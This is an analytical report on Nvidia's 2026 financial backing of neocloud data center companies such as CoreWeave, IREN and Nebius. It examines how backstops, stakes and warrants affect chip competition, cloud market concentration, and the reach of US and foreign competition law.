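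AMD, the second-largest GPU maker, had data center revenue of $6.7 billion in a recent quarter, according to 夏. That figure includes sales of central processors. Nvidia's data center revenue in the July quarter was 13 times as large.

### What the contracts require

Nvidia's agreement for the Ohio campus limits the site almost entirely to Nvidia's AI equipment. Neither IREN nor CoreWeave has announced a similar restriction, and no disclosed term stops either from buying other makers' chips. Their contracts could contain conditions they have not announced.

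CoreWeave said in its announcement that it intends to build on Nvidia's technology. Nvidia described CoreWeave as "a cloud platform built on NVIDIA infrastructure". That description is fair, but it doesn't oblige CoreWeave to keep using Nvidia's infrastructure.

IREN's plan covers up to 5 gigawatts of "DSX-aligned" data centers. Nvidia calls DSX an "AI factory architecture". The companies did not define "aligned", which might mean that IREN will follow Nvidia's full design or only that Nvidia's systems will fit in the buildings. The plan is non-binding either way, so the phrase doesn't commit IREN to buy Nvidia's chips or to keep other chips out.

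A capacity backstop restricts the neocloud's choice of chips only for the capacity that Nvidia promises to rent, where the neocloud has to buy Nvidia systems. Nothing in Nvidia's published description prevents the neocloud from putting AMD or Google chips in its other buildings.

### Pressure outside the contracts

A data center built around Nvidia's systems could be expensive to adapt for another supplier. Suppose IREN builds a 1-gigawatt site to Nvidia's design and later wants to use a rival's chips. The real estate and power equipment might cost about $14 billion, based on the earlier estimate of $41 billion for a whole campus. If IREN had to redo 5% of that work, it would spend $0.7 billion. The rival could cover this with a discount of 2% to 3%, assuming its equipment would otherwise cost the same $25 billion to $40 billion as Nvidia's.

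A delay would probably cost more. At the price in Nvidia's contract with IREN, a gigawatt brings in about $11 billion a year, so closing a one-gigawatt site for three months would cost about $2.8 billion in revenue. But IREN hasn't yet built most of its 5 gigawatts of capacity, so it can still change the building designs cheaply. The land and grid connections would suit any maker's chips.

Early access to new chips may matter more. CoreWeave plans to be an early user of several Nvidia products, although its announcement doesn't promise delivery dates or priority over other customers. While chips are scarce, a neocloud might worry that Nvidia would serve other customers first if it bought from AMD. That worry could influence its decisions even without a threat from Nvidia. There is no public sign that Nvidia threatened CoreWeave or IREN.

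A company that expects to need more financial support from Nvidia has a similar reason to stay loyal to it. Firmus was negotiating with Nvidia for money after outside investors turned it down, so it could not easily risk upsetting Nvidia. CoreWeave has less reason to worry about losing future backstops, because Huang said it would not need another one.

The companies' purchases are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave have all received Nvidia's support and still base their hardware plans on Nvidia, according to a press summary by the market researcher TrendForce. In Lambda's case, Nvidia signed a $1.5 billion agreement in September 2025 to rent about 18,000 GPUs for four years. But CoreWeave had built its business on Nvidia's chips long before the 2026 investment, and customers often want chips that already run their software.

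Other cloud companies have bought chips from Nvidia's rivals. Crusoe, which counts Nvidia among its investors, is installing AMD chips in an Ohio data center. In November 2026, The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that smaller rivals had begun to win over customers even before Huang resigned. Its example was Cirrascale, a cloud provider with 25 data centers.

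### How a supplier can shut out a rival

A supplier can keep a competitor out by signing up only some of the buyers. *Naked Exclusion* (1991), by the economists Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, examines a rival that can survive only if it reaches a minimum size. If a buyer expects enough others to sign exclusive contracts with the established supplier, it also expects the rival to fail. It then loses little by signing, so a small payment may persuade it. All the buyers can end up paying high prices they would have avoided by refusing together.

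*Naked Exclusion: Comment* (Segal and Whinston, 2000) showed that an established supplier can shut out a rival more easily if it offers different buyers different terms, because it can pay just enough of them to keep the rival too small to compete. Nvidia also negotiates its support separately with each neocloud, though it hasn't disclosed exclusive contracts with them.

Suppose neoclouds plan 20 sites of equal size. A new chip maker has to spend $2.4 billion on design and software. It then makes a profit of $300 million on the chips for each site, so it needs to win eight sites to recover that spending. It expects to win half of the sites where it is allowed to compete.

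| Sites that can use only Nvidia | Sites open to the rival | Sites the rival wins | Rival's profit, in billions of dollars |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | −0.6 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | −1.2 |

Nvidia can keep this rival out by securing just over a fifth of the sites. If the rival's chips would save neoclouds $200 million per site, they lose $2 billion in savings when it fails, across the ten sites it would have won. But once eight sites are committed to Nvidia, the owner of a ninth gains nothing by refusing to commit on its own, because the rival already expects to lose money.

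The result changes if a large customer outside this group orders enough chips for eight sites. That would cover the rival's fixed cost, and the rival could then sell profitably to any neocloud that remained open. Google is in a similar position because it buys so many of its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. AMD also has large customers. Oracle planned to start with 50,000 of AMD's MI450 chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

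Nvidia's support probably covers too little of the market to shut out companies of that size. The equipment it could help finance equaled an estimated 4% to 11% of Nvidia's October-quarter revenue, assuming deliveries over two years. If Nvidia supplies 65.5% of all new computing power, that equipment would make up about 3% to 7% of all new computing power. The Ohio campus could add about five percentage points once deliveries begin.

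A start-up that can't sell to hyperscalers has a much smaller market. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If everyone else buys 29% of new capacity, Nvidia's support would cover roughly 9% to 25% of their purchases, even without Ohio. The upper end is above the one-fifth threshold in the example. But the real threshold could be quite different, and most of this equipment doesn't appear to come with a ban on other chips elsewhere in the buyer's data centers.

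Competition between neoclouds can also help a new chip maker. Fumagalli and Motta (2006), in *Exclusive Dealing and Entry, when Buyers Compete*, showed that one buyer without an exclusive contract may be enough for a new supplier to enter a market. A neocloud that buys the new chip maker's cheaper chips can undercut its competitors and take their customers until its own orders give the chip maker the volume it needs. Neoclouds do compete for many of the same customers, but a neocloud that needed more power and financing in 2026 couldn't expand quickly to serve more of them.

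### What a stake changes

Nvidia's share purchases affect incentives differently. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) distinguishes between a shareholder's claim on a company's profits and its control over the company's decisions. A small shareholder may have a claim on profits without much control.

Suppose Nvidia owns 7% of a neocloud, about what it would own of IREN if it fully used its right to buy shares. The neocloud can buy equipment from Nvidia for $1 billion or equally good equipment from a rival for $900 million. Buying from the rival would save the neocloud $100 million and add about $7 million to the value of Nvidia's stake. But Nvidia would lose about $750 million in gross profit, unless it could sell the equipment to someone else.

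Nvidia therefore still wants the neocloud to choose its equipment. If Nvidia controlled the purchasing decision, it could reject the rival's cheaper offer, which would cost the other shareholders $93 million. It normally couldn't do that with 7% of the votes. The neocloud's managers would have good reason to choose the rival, unless they feared losing future support or access to chips.

The stake also slightly reduces what a discount costs Nvidia. If Nvidia matched the rival's price, it would lose $100 million of revenue but get about $7 million back through its shares, and it would still make roughly $650 million in gross profit. Nvidia's high profit margin gives it a lot of room to respond to cheaper chips, and financial support is one way to do so without cutting prices for everyone.

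### When support creates new capacity

Nvidia's rivals don't lose a sale when Nvidia helps build a data center that nobody else would have financed. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026), chip production was the main limit on AI computing in early 2026, but by the middle of the year financing had become one of the largest obstacles. When financing is hard to get, a backstop can increase the supply of computing power and give AI developers more places to rent it.

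Some of the new sites use grid connections that a rival chip maker needs, since a neocloud can't give the same connection to two suppliers. Nvidia has also ordered $279 billion of memory, manufacturing capacity and other supplies, so a rival that found a willing neocloud could still struggle to make enough chips. Those orders would affect competition even if Nvidia gave neoclouds no financial support.

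Hyperscalers' own chips also limit Nvidia's power. Google now sells its TPUs as well as using them. In October 2026, Parekh reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs and that Oracle would offer them in its cloud from 2027. OpenAI made its plan two months after Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's leases. The Ohio exclusivity evidently leaves OpenAI free to use other chips elsewhere.

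Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an even larger commitment to Google's chips. Its stock market filing lists $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips. Parekh puts Anthropic's total TPU commitments at about $400 billion, but that includes $114.5 billion of Google Cloud services that may not all use TPUs, and at least $125 billion of possible later spending. The leases alone are worth far more than Nvidia has promised to all neoclouds.

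### Google's and AMD's support for customers

Google was guaranteeing data center leases before most of Nvidia's 2026 deals. In 2025 it backed Fluidstack, a neocloud that rents buildings from bitcoin miners. The largest Fluidstack deal was at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York. Google agreed to cover $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations and received warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*, an announcement by Paul, Weiss, a law firm involved in the deal.

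Google also backed $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's obligations at a 168-megawatt joint venture in Abernathy, Texas, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack*. It backed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations for another 168 megawatts leased from Cipher Mining. Google was due to receive warrants for about 24 million Cipher shares, or 5.4% of the company, according to Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*.

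Those three commitments total $5.9 billion on the terms signed in 2025, compared with the $3.5 billion of neocloud lease guarantees that Nvidia reported in July 2026. Google took warrants in the landlords, while Nvidia took its warrant in IREN, the company that rents out the GPUs.

Lenders valued the guarantees. Bloomberg's *'Google Backstop' Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reported that investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for TeraWulf's $3.2 billion bond sale. Moody's and Fitch still rated the bonds just below investment grade. Google had promised to support Fluidstack's lease payments, which is weaker protection for bondholders than a promise to repay the bonds.

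It is less clear that Google used these deals to sell its chips. Fluidstack runs TPUs in some of its data centers, according to Parekh. But *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), by Fluidstack's law firm Cooley, described the Lake Mariner capacity as GPU capacity, and GPUs are a different type of chip. Cooley may have used "GPU" loosely to include TPUs, or the site may have been meant for Nvidia or AMD hardware.

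AMD's deals are more clearly tied to its own chips:

| Customer | AMD's support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | Support for a $300 million loan, with a promise to rent the chips back if Crusoe can't find customers | Reported in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company | Agreed in 2025, with conditions |
| Meta | A right to acquire up to 10% of AMD | Announced in February 2026 |
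| Anthropic | Support for some data center debt | Possible, not a signed deal |

The Crusoe deal is very similar to Nvidia's capacity backstops. Reuters (2026), citing The Information, reported that Crusoe's loan from Goldman Sachs has an interest rate of around 6%, much lower than Crusoe could have obtained without AMD. IREN pays the same rate on its loan for the Microsoft contract. AMD can therefore reassure a neocloud's lender about as much as an investment-grade customer would, at least on a small loan.

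AMD's deals with OpenAI and Meta give those customers rights to AMD shares, whereas Nvidia's deal with IREN gave Nvidia a right to buy shares in its customer. OpenAI gets the AMD shares only if both companies meet operational and share-price targets, according to Sherwood News' *AMD to effectively guarantee a loan to AI startup Crusoe*. Sherwood News thought AMD was having to "go the extra mile" to persuade companies to use its chips.

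Meta's deal with AMD could be worth up to $100 billion (Chapman, 2026, *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*). If AMD were worth a hypothetical $300 billion and Meta paid almost nothing for a 10% stake, the shares would equal a 30% discount on $100 billion of purchases. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost, whereas Nvidia hasn't needed to give up its own shares to win customers.

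AMD might also support some of the debt for Anthropic's future data centers, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, a newsletter article that cites the Wall Street Journal. Broadcom has gone further and is working with Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing power for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. They closed the first $35 billion in June 2026, for 1 gigawatt that Anthropic was already installing. Nvidia's $500 billion plan with investment firms was non-binding when it was announced two months later.

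### More choice for buyers, higher costs for start-ups

This competition in financing has probably given large buyers more choice. OpenAI and Anthropic can make several suppliers compete for their orders, each of which can offer credit or shares as well as chips. Neoclouds have gained less, because although Crusoe's deal with AMD gives them a precedent, $300 million would pay for only a small part of a large data center.

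The same deals make it more expensive for small chip makers to enter the market. According to 夏, about 150 companies are developing more than 200 AI chip designs, and few of them could offer a guarantee that a bank would value. In the earlier backstop example, the neocloud repays an $800 million loan in five equal yearly payments. Cutting the interest rate from 9% to 6% lowers each payment from about $206 million to $190 million, which saves about $80 million in total. To match that saving, a start-up without good credit would have to cut the price of the $1 billion of equipment by about 8%. Even then, the bank might refuse to lend without a promise to rent the unsold capacity.

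A start-up also has less to offer in shares. In the example above, a tenth of AMD would be worth $30 billion, while a tenth of a $3 billion chip company would be worth $300 million. Nvidia's support therefore seems unlikely to drive out Google or AMD, but it helps create a market in which chip makers need more than a good chip to win a large order.

A start-up can avoid part of this problem by selling to a customer that already has access to money. Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, has OpenAI as a customer, according to Parekh. An order from a major AI lab can give a small chip maker the volume it needs without a neocloud, but the chip maker then depends heavily on that lab.

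## Effects on competition between cloud providers

Nvidia's support could spread control of AI computing by helping neoclouds compete with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It could also concentrate control in the few neoclouds that Nvidia backs. Before most of Nvidia's 2026 deals, the share of the world's AI computing power owned by the five largest hyperscalers rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

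### Who owns AI computing and who uses it

The table shows who owned the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. It combines several Epoch AI estimates, including those in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

| Owner | Share of computing power |
|---|---:|
| Google | 25% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 36% |
| Meta | 10% |
| Chinese companies | 5% |
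| CoreWeave | 4% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 3% |
| Everyone else | 17% |

Neoclouds may own more than half of the last group. If they get as much computing power from each unit of electricity as CoreWeave does, the 3 gigawatts they had installed by then would power about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the world total.

There is little sign that neoclouds gained on the hyperscalers in 2026, even with Nvidia's help. Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers owned about 60% of all Nvidia computing power at the end of 2025. They accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the October 2026 quarter, but they pay 5% to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do, so they probably got 57% to 59% of the chips. Neoclouds and other buyers were therefore roughly keeping up.

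The companies that develop the leading AI models own much less than they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| AI developer | Thousands of H100-equivalents used | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | Amazon, Google |
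| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | SpaceXAI |

The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Together the five used about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were installed and running at the time, so the five used a little under 40% of them. OpenAI and Anthropic used 18% but owned almost none.

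A company can own a data center without controlling how it is used. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by its competitor SpaceXAI. The site holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, more than half of what SpaceXAI owned at the end of 2025. Anthropic decides which models run there until the contract ends.

At a neocloud, control can be split among even more companies. CoreWeave leases nearly all of its 49 data centers, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. It owns the GPUs inside them, but its lenders may be able to take the GPUs if it defaults. Microsoft rents some computing power from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI counts those chips as the neoclouds', so its figures understate how much computing power Microsoft can sell.

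### How a hyperscaler can rent most of a neocloud

In May 2026, IREN had contracts worth $3.1 billion a year. Microsoft accounted for $1.9 billion (61%), Nvidia for $0.7 billion (23%) and all other customers for $0.5 billion. By the end of September, new customers had reduced Microsoft's share to 48% and Nvidia's to 17%, measured by total backlog. Their shares of yearly revenue were probably even lower, because many of the new contracts are shorter and so add less to the backlog for each dollar of yearly revenue.

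Microsoft's share of IREN's running machines was rising at the same time. Horizon 1, IREN's first data center for Microsoft, probably made up more than half of the 93 megawatts of computers IREN was running in September. If IREN finishes the other three data centers for Microsoft and reaches its goal of about 300 megawatts, Microsoft will be renting two-thirds of its capacity.

Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and accounted for about 35% of its backlog at the end of that year. CoreWeave's other customers include OpenAI, Meta and, since April 2026, Anthropic. Its backlog reached $99.4 billion in March 2026. Nvidia's $6.3 billion order would be about 6% of that if CoreWeave counts the order at its full initial value.

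This dependence arises largely because lenders prefer borrowers with a strong long-term customer. According to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), CoreWeave paid 5.9% on an $8.5 billion loan backed by a contract with Meta, when its unsecured bonds yielded about 10%. But a new data center rented entirely to a hyperscaler adds to that company's capacity instead of competing with it.

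Hyperscalers may not always need capacity from neoclouds. According to Creative Strategies' *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, described outside capacity as a bridge until more of its own is ready. In *The AI Cloud Stack*, Bajarin (2026) called neoclouds "a direct proxy for hyperscaler urgency". Many of the big five-year contracts will end around 2031, and a neocloud that hasn't found other customers by then could lose most of its income at once.

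Nvidia's capacity backstops could reduce this dependence. With a backstop, a neocloud can get a loan and still rent to companies that run AI models for others, which often refuse to commit for longer than a year. Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted the full price in advance. In the analysts' example, a one-year rental of a GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, starts at $6.75 an hour, compared with about $4 on a six-year contract.

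This is the best argument that Nvidia's support spreads access to computing, although the support helps renters more than it changes who owns the chips. The backstops probably cover only about a tenth of neocloud capacity. SemiAnalysis, the analysts' firm, also advises lenders on these loans, so it has an interest in their success.

### Forecasts of which neoclouds will survive

In October 2026, Elon Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds and said few would survive. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns* that Musk based this on lenders having almost stopped funding companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. Musk runs SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI and competes with neoclouds by renting out its own data centers. He said SpaceX had just secured $40 billion of debt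 for Nvidia GPUs. He did not say when the consolidation would happen or how many neoclouds would survive.

Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to neoclouds, replied that their funding shortage would eventually end, according to *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang clash over neocloud survival* (Liang, 2026). *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) gave a milder forecast, which would mean about 40 failures if there are 200 neoclouds. It was published in June, before borrowing costs jumped.

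The number of neoclouds is a poor predictor of competition because they differ so much in size. CoreWeave ran 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, about 28% of all neocloud capacity. Its failure would affect the whole market, while a hundred tiny companies could close without much effect on prices. Bankruptcy also doesn't always remove capacity, because a new owner can keep the data centers running.

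Forecasts of the sector's size differ just as widely. Gartner (2026) expects neoclouds to have 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) implies about $250 billion for 2030, nearly five times as much. The two firms probably count different services. Gartner's figure looks low if it covers all neocloud revenue, which Synergy Research Group put at $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

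### Money, chips and referrals

Interest rates could easily determine which neoclouds survive. In a model by Nishball and colleagues, raising a neocloud's total cost of funding from 5.6% to 10% cuts its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. They expected the cost of loans with an Nvidia backstop to fall between the 5.9% on CoreWeave's Meta loan and 10%.

That was a forecast, and there is still no good comparison of similar neoclouds with and without Nvidia's backing. The known loans mostly show the value of a strong customer. IREN's cheapest large GPU loan relied on its contract with Microsoft, while CoreWeave's bond yields passed 15% in October despite Nvidia's $2 billion share purchase. Nvidia may also choose companies that could already borrow more easily than others, which would make its help look more effective than it is.

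An Nvidia backstop can also lower a neocloud's returns, because Nvidia takes part of the revenue. In the analysts' example, a neocloud that rents its chips out for a year at a time earns an annual return of 25.4% with a backstop and 40.7% without one.

The evidence on access to chips is somewhat stronger. Nvidia said in August that Nebius would be the first to receive its Groq 3 LPX system, which is built to run AI models at high speed. CoreWeave said in its 2025 listing documents, quoted by I/O Fund, that it was among the first to run large clusters of several earlier Nvidia chips. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* says chip makers often give neoclouds preferential access to chips, which improves their chances of survival.

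At the price in IREN's contract with Nvidia, a delivery that let a 100-megawatt site open three months sooner would bring in about $280 million of extra revenue in those three months.

Early deliveries may not result from Nvidia's investments. Oracle, a hyperscaler that doesn't need Nvidia's credit, was among the first to receive its new Vera processors. CoreWeave said it had installed more than 50,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs within weeks of getting access to the buildings. Nvidia would have good reason to supply CoreWeave early at that speed, even if it owned no shares in the company.

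Colette Kress said Nvidia also connects neoclouds with customers from its "vast developer ecosystem". According to Parekh, an Nvidia team helps them find sites with available power. A backstop gives Nvidia a reason to favor some neoclouds over others, although Kress called the company "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud".

In the earlier backstop example, Nvidia would be $106 million a year better off if it sent enough customers to fill a site that is 70% sold, but it would gain none of that by sending them to a neocloud without a backstop. No public evidence shows that Nvidia steers customers this way, but an unbacked neocloud would have trouble finding out if it did.

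### A concentration index, calculated twice

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how concentrated a market is. It is calculated by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. A market split equally among ten companies has an index of 1,000, and a monopoly has an index of 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

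The following example uses the 8 gigawatts of capacity that Nvidia expects neoclouds to have at the end of 2026. CoreWeave's and IREN's shares are based on their targets of 1.7 gigawatts and 480 megawatts. The other shares are assumptions.

| Company | Share | Backed by Nvidia |
|---|---:|---|
| CoreWeave | 21% | Yes |
| Nebius | 10% | Yes |
| IREN | 6% | Yes |
| Lambda, Nscale and Firmus | 3% each | Yes |
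| 54 other neoclouds | 1% each | No |

If every company is independent, the index is 441 + 100 + 36 + 27 + 54 = 658, which is low. If the six backed companies, which together have 46% of the market, act as one group, the index is 2,116 + 54 = 2,170, which is high.

The result also depends on whether customers see hyperscalers as an alternative to neoclouds. Suppose neoclouds have only 20% of a larger market, the share Gartner forecasts for 2030, and four hyperscalers have 20% each.

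| Market | Backed neoclouds independent | Backed neoclouds as one group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neoclouds only | 658 | 2,170 |
| Neoclouds and hyperscalers | 1,626 | 1,687 |

Nvidia's influence hardly changes the concentration index in the larger market, because hyperscalers account for nearly all of the index. The narrower market matters more for a customer that hyperscalers can't serve, such as a government that wants a local provider. Neither calculation counts the neocloud capacity that hyperscalers rent. Including it would make the larger market more concentrated.

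### What Nvidia can and cannot control

Counting the neoclouds Nvidia backs as one group overstates Nvidia's power. A shareholder with around 7% of a company normally can't decide what it charges or whom it serves, and IREN's warrant carries no votes until Nvidia exercises it. Neither IREN nor CoreWeave has announced terms that give Nvidia such control. Nvidia controls how the 60 megawatts it rents from IREN is used, but only as a customer.

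Nvidia also has a strong reason to want neoclouds to compete. In the backstop example, it makes about $750 million of gross profit on the equipment and at most $125 million from five years of revenue sharing. Lower rents attract more customers, who need more GPUs, so Nvidia would gain little by helping neoclouds charge more if they then bought fewer chips.

Counting the six as fully independent is also problematic, because they may all hope for Nvidia's next investment or early access to its chips. Where Nvidia shares in a neocloud's revenue, it presumably has to see how much other customers pay, so it could learn several competitors' prices. In a slump, the backstops could also keep several of the six from cutting prices at the same time.

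Nvidia's influence is greatest over companies that can't easily raise money elsewhere. CoreWeave could probably ignore Nvidia's advice. But if Nvidia had asked Firmus during their talks in October to build in a certain place or turn down a certain customer, Firmus would have found it hard to refuse, however few shares Nvidia owned.

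## What competition law can reach

Under US competition law, the form of Nvidia's support for a neocloud affects whether the government must be notified in advance. A share purchase may require notice before it closes. A warrant normally requires notice only when the holder exercises it, and a capacity backstop or lease guarantee generally requires none. Authorities can still challenge any of these arrangements later, but they have to prove that it harms competition.

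### Notice for shares and warrants

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires a company to report a large purchase of shares to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. Either agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents in a "second request." In February 2026, the reporting threshold rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million of a company's voting shares, counting any the buyer already owns.

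The act exempts a buyer that would hold no more than 10% of the votes and buys "solely for the purpose of investment". The FTC's rules define this as having no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions. In 2016 the investment firm ValueAct paid $11 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had relied on the exemption while planning to influence two oil service companies.

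Nvidia's $2 billion purchase of CoreWeave shares in January was about 16 times the filing threshold at the time, so Nvidia had to file unless it qualified as a passive investor or a filing from the previous five years already covered a stake of that size. Its share of the votes was probably below the 10% limit for passive investors, because it bought ordinary shares and some other CoreWeave shares carry ten votes each. But it is hard to call Nvidia passive, since it was also planning data centers with CoreWeave. Filings are confidential, so it isn't publicly known whether Nvidia filed or relied on one of these exceptions.

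Nvidia agreed in 2025 to buy about 4% of the chip maker Intel for $5 billion, and an FTC notice that December showed that the antitrust agencies had cleared the purchase. Nvidia evidently did not rely on the exemption for passive stakes of up to 10%, which suggests that it may not rely on it for similar investments.

Receiving a warrant is normally exempt from filing because a warrant carries no votes, but exercising it counts as a purchase of shares. For a listed company, the agencies value those shares at the market price or the purchase price, whichever is higher. If Nvidia exercised its whole right to buy 30 million IREN shares, the agencies would value the purchase at $2.1 billion or more. At $70 a share and the 2026 threshold, Nvidia could buy only about 1.9 million of those shares before size alone required a filing.

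The same rule treats Nebius' pre-funded warrant very differently from CoreWeave's share sale. Nvidia could generally pay Nebius the $2 billion at once and delay any filing until it converted the warrant into voting shares, by which time Nebius might already have spent the money.

### What IREN's condition may mean

Nvidia says its right to buy IREN shares is "subject to certain conditions including regulatory". US merger notification is probably one of those conditions, since it would apply when Nvidia exercised the right. Nvidia would own about 7% of IREN, so it could claim the exemption for passive investors who hold 10% or less, but its plan to help shape IREN's data centers would weaken that claim.

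Australian foreign investment rules might also apply, because IREN is an Australian company. They generally apply once a private foreign investor's stake reaches 20%. For businesses that matter to national security, the threshold drops to 10%, or to 5% if the investor also has an agreement relating to the two companies' businesses. Nvidia's 7% stake is between the 5% and 10% thresholds. It is unclear whether IREN would count as a national security business, especially since its main sites are in Texas and Canada.

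The condition could cover either set of rules, both or something else. It doesn't show that an authority has objected.

A filing for the shares could lead officials to examine the cloud contract too. *IREN $2.1 billion private placement*, an announcement by IREN's lawyers at Davis Polk, says IREN issued the right to buy them "in connection with" its agreement to provide computing services to Nvidia.

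### When a small stake breaks the law

The filing rules only determine when the government gets notice of a purchase. Its legality depends on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans buying any part of a company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. Section 7 applies to purchases of any size, and the government can sue years after a deal closes.

In the closest precedent, a supplier owned part of its customer. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against du Pont because its stake had helped it win GM's orders for paint and fabrics.

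An authority could cite the du Pont case against Nvidia's stakes, but its facts would be weaker. Du Pont's stake in GM was more than three times the size of the one Nvidia would have in IREN, and GM was the largest US carmaker. Neoclouds also bought chips from Nvidia before it took stakes in them. The authority would need evidence that Nvidia's stake, rather than the quality of its chips or their software, was keeping a rival out.

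Other countries' merger rules cover fewer small stakes. EU rules apply when a buyer gains control of a company. UK rules can apply at the lower threshold of "material influence", which contracts can help establish. But in March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had not gained control over it.

### Backstops and guarantees without shares

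A promise to rent computers or cover a lease gives Nvidia no shares, so an authority would normally have to challenge such a promise under the rules on business conduct. These include the Sherman Act's bans on monopolization and on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Each kind of case has different requirements.

An exclusive dealing case would concern customers that agree not to use rival chips. The authority would have to show that the agreements close off a substantial part of the market and that the harm outweighs benefits such as new capacity. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a 20-year exclusive coal contract that covered less than 1% of the market. In the 2001 Microsoft case, an appeals court said illegal agreements usually close off about 40% or 50% of the market, though a lower share may be enough against a monopolist.

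Nvidia's support for neoclouds appears to fall well short of that. By the earlier estimate, it covers at most about a quarter of new computing power, even excluding hyperscalers' purchases. Most of the agreements also have no known ban on rival chips. The Ohio campus, which the estimate excludes, is the clearest exception, but its exclusivity doesn't stop OpenAI from using other chips elsewhere.

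A monopolization case requires proof that Nvidia has monopoly power and keeps it through conduct other than offering a better product. Whether it has monopoly power depends on how the market is defined. Including the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves would lower Nvidia's share from around 90% to about two-thirds. To prove the conduct, the authority might look for evidence that Nvidia delayed chips or withdrew support when a neocloud bought from AMD. An email from Nvidia threatening to cut off a customer would be much stronger evidence than the customer's unspoken fear of losing access.

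Another possibility is tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. U.S. Steel faced a tying claim after it financed a property developer on the condition that he buy its prefabricated houses. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that credit could count as the first product in a tie. But U.S. Steel won when the case returned in 1977, because its generous loans didn't prove that it had power over the market for credit.

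Nvidia's backstops resemble those loans, since a neocloud gets one only if it buys Nvidia's systems. An authority would have to show that other companies couldn't offer comparable support. AMD's backing for Crusoe's loan and Google's guarantees for Fluidstack would make that difficult, although neither proves that a company like Firmus could have found another backer. A tying case based on scarce chips would be more promising than one based on credit, because Nvidia's market power in chips is easier to prove.

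An authority could also argue that the support is a hidden discount meant to drive out rivals. US courts require proof that the price is below cost and that the seller can later recover its losses. In the earlier backstop example, with the site 70% sold, Nvidia keeps $595 million of the $1 billion sale after paying rent, more than twice the roughly $250 million cost of making the equipment. Only a much deeper slump would bring the price below cost. Even then, courts would probably focus on what Nvidia expected when it made the promise.

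### What authorities have done

As of early December 2026, no authority was known to have brought a case over Nvidia's support for neoclouds. The table separates the official record from press reports.

| Authority | Subject | Latest known status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's deals, stakes and sales practices | Investigation, no lawsuit | Press reports |
| US Justice Department | Purchase of Hugging Face | Asking questions in October 2026 | Press reports |
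| French competition authority | Nvidia's conduct | Nearly complete in July 2026 | Regulator's statement |
| Chinese market regulator | Conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 | Official announcement |
| EU, UK, US, Chinese and South Korean regulators | Sales, supply and agreements | Requests for information | Nvidia's filing |

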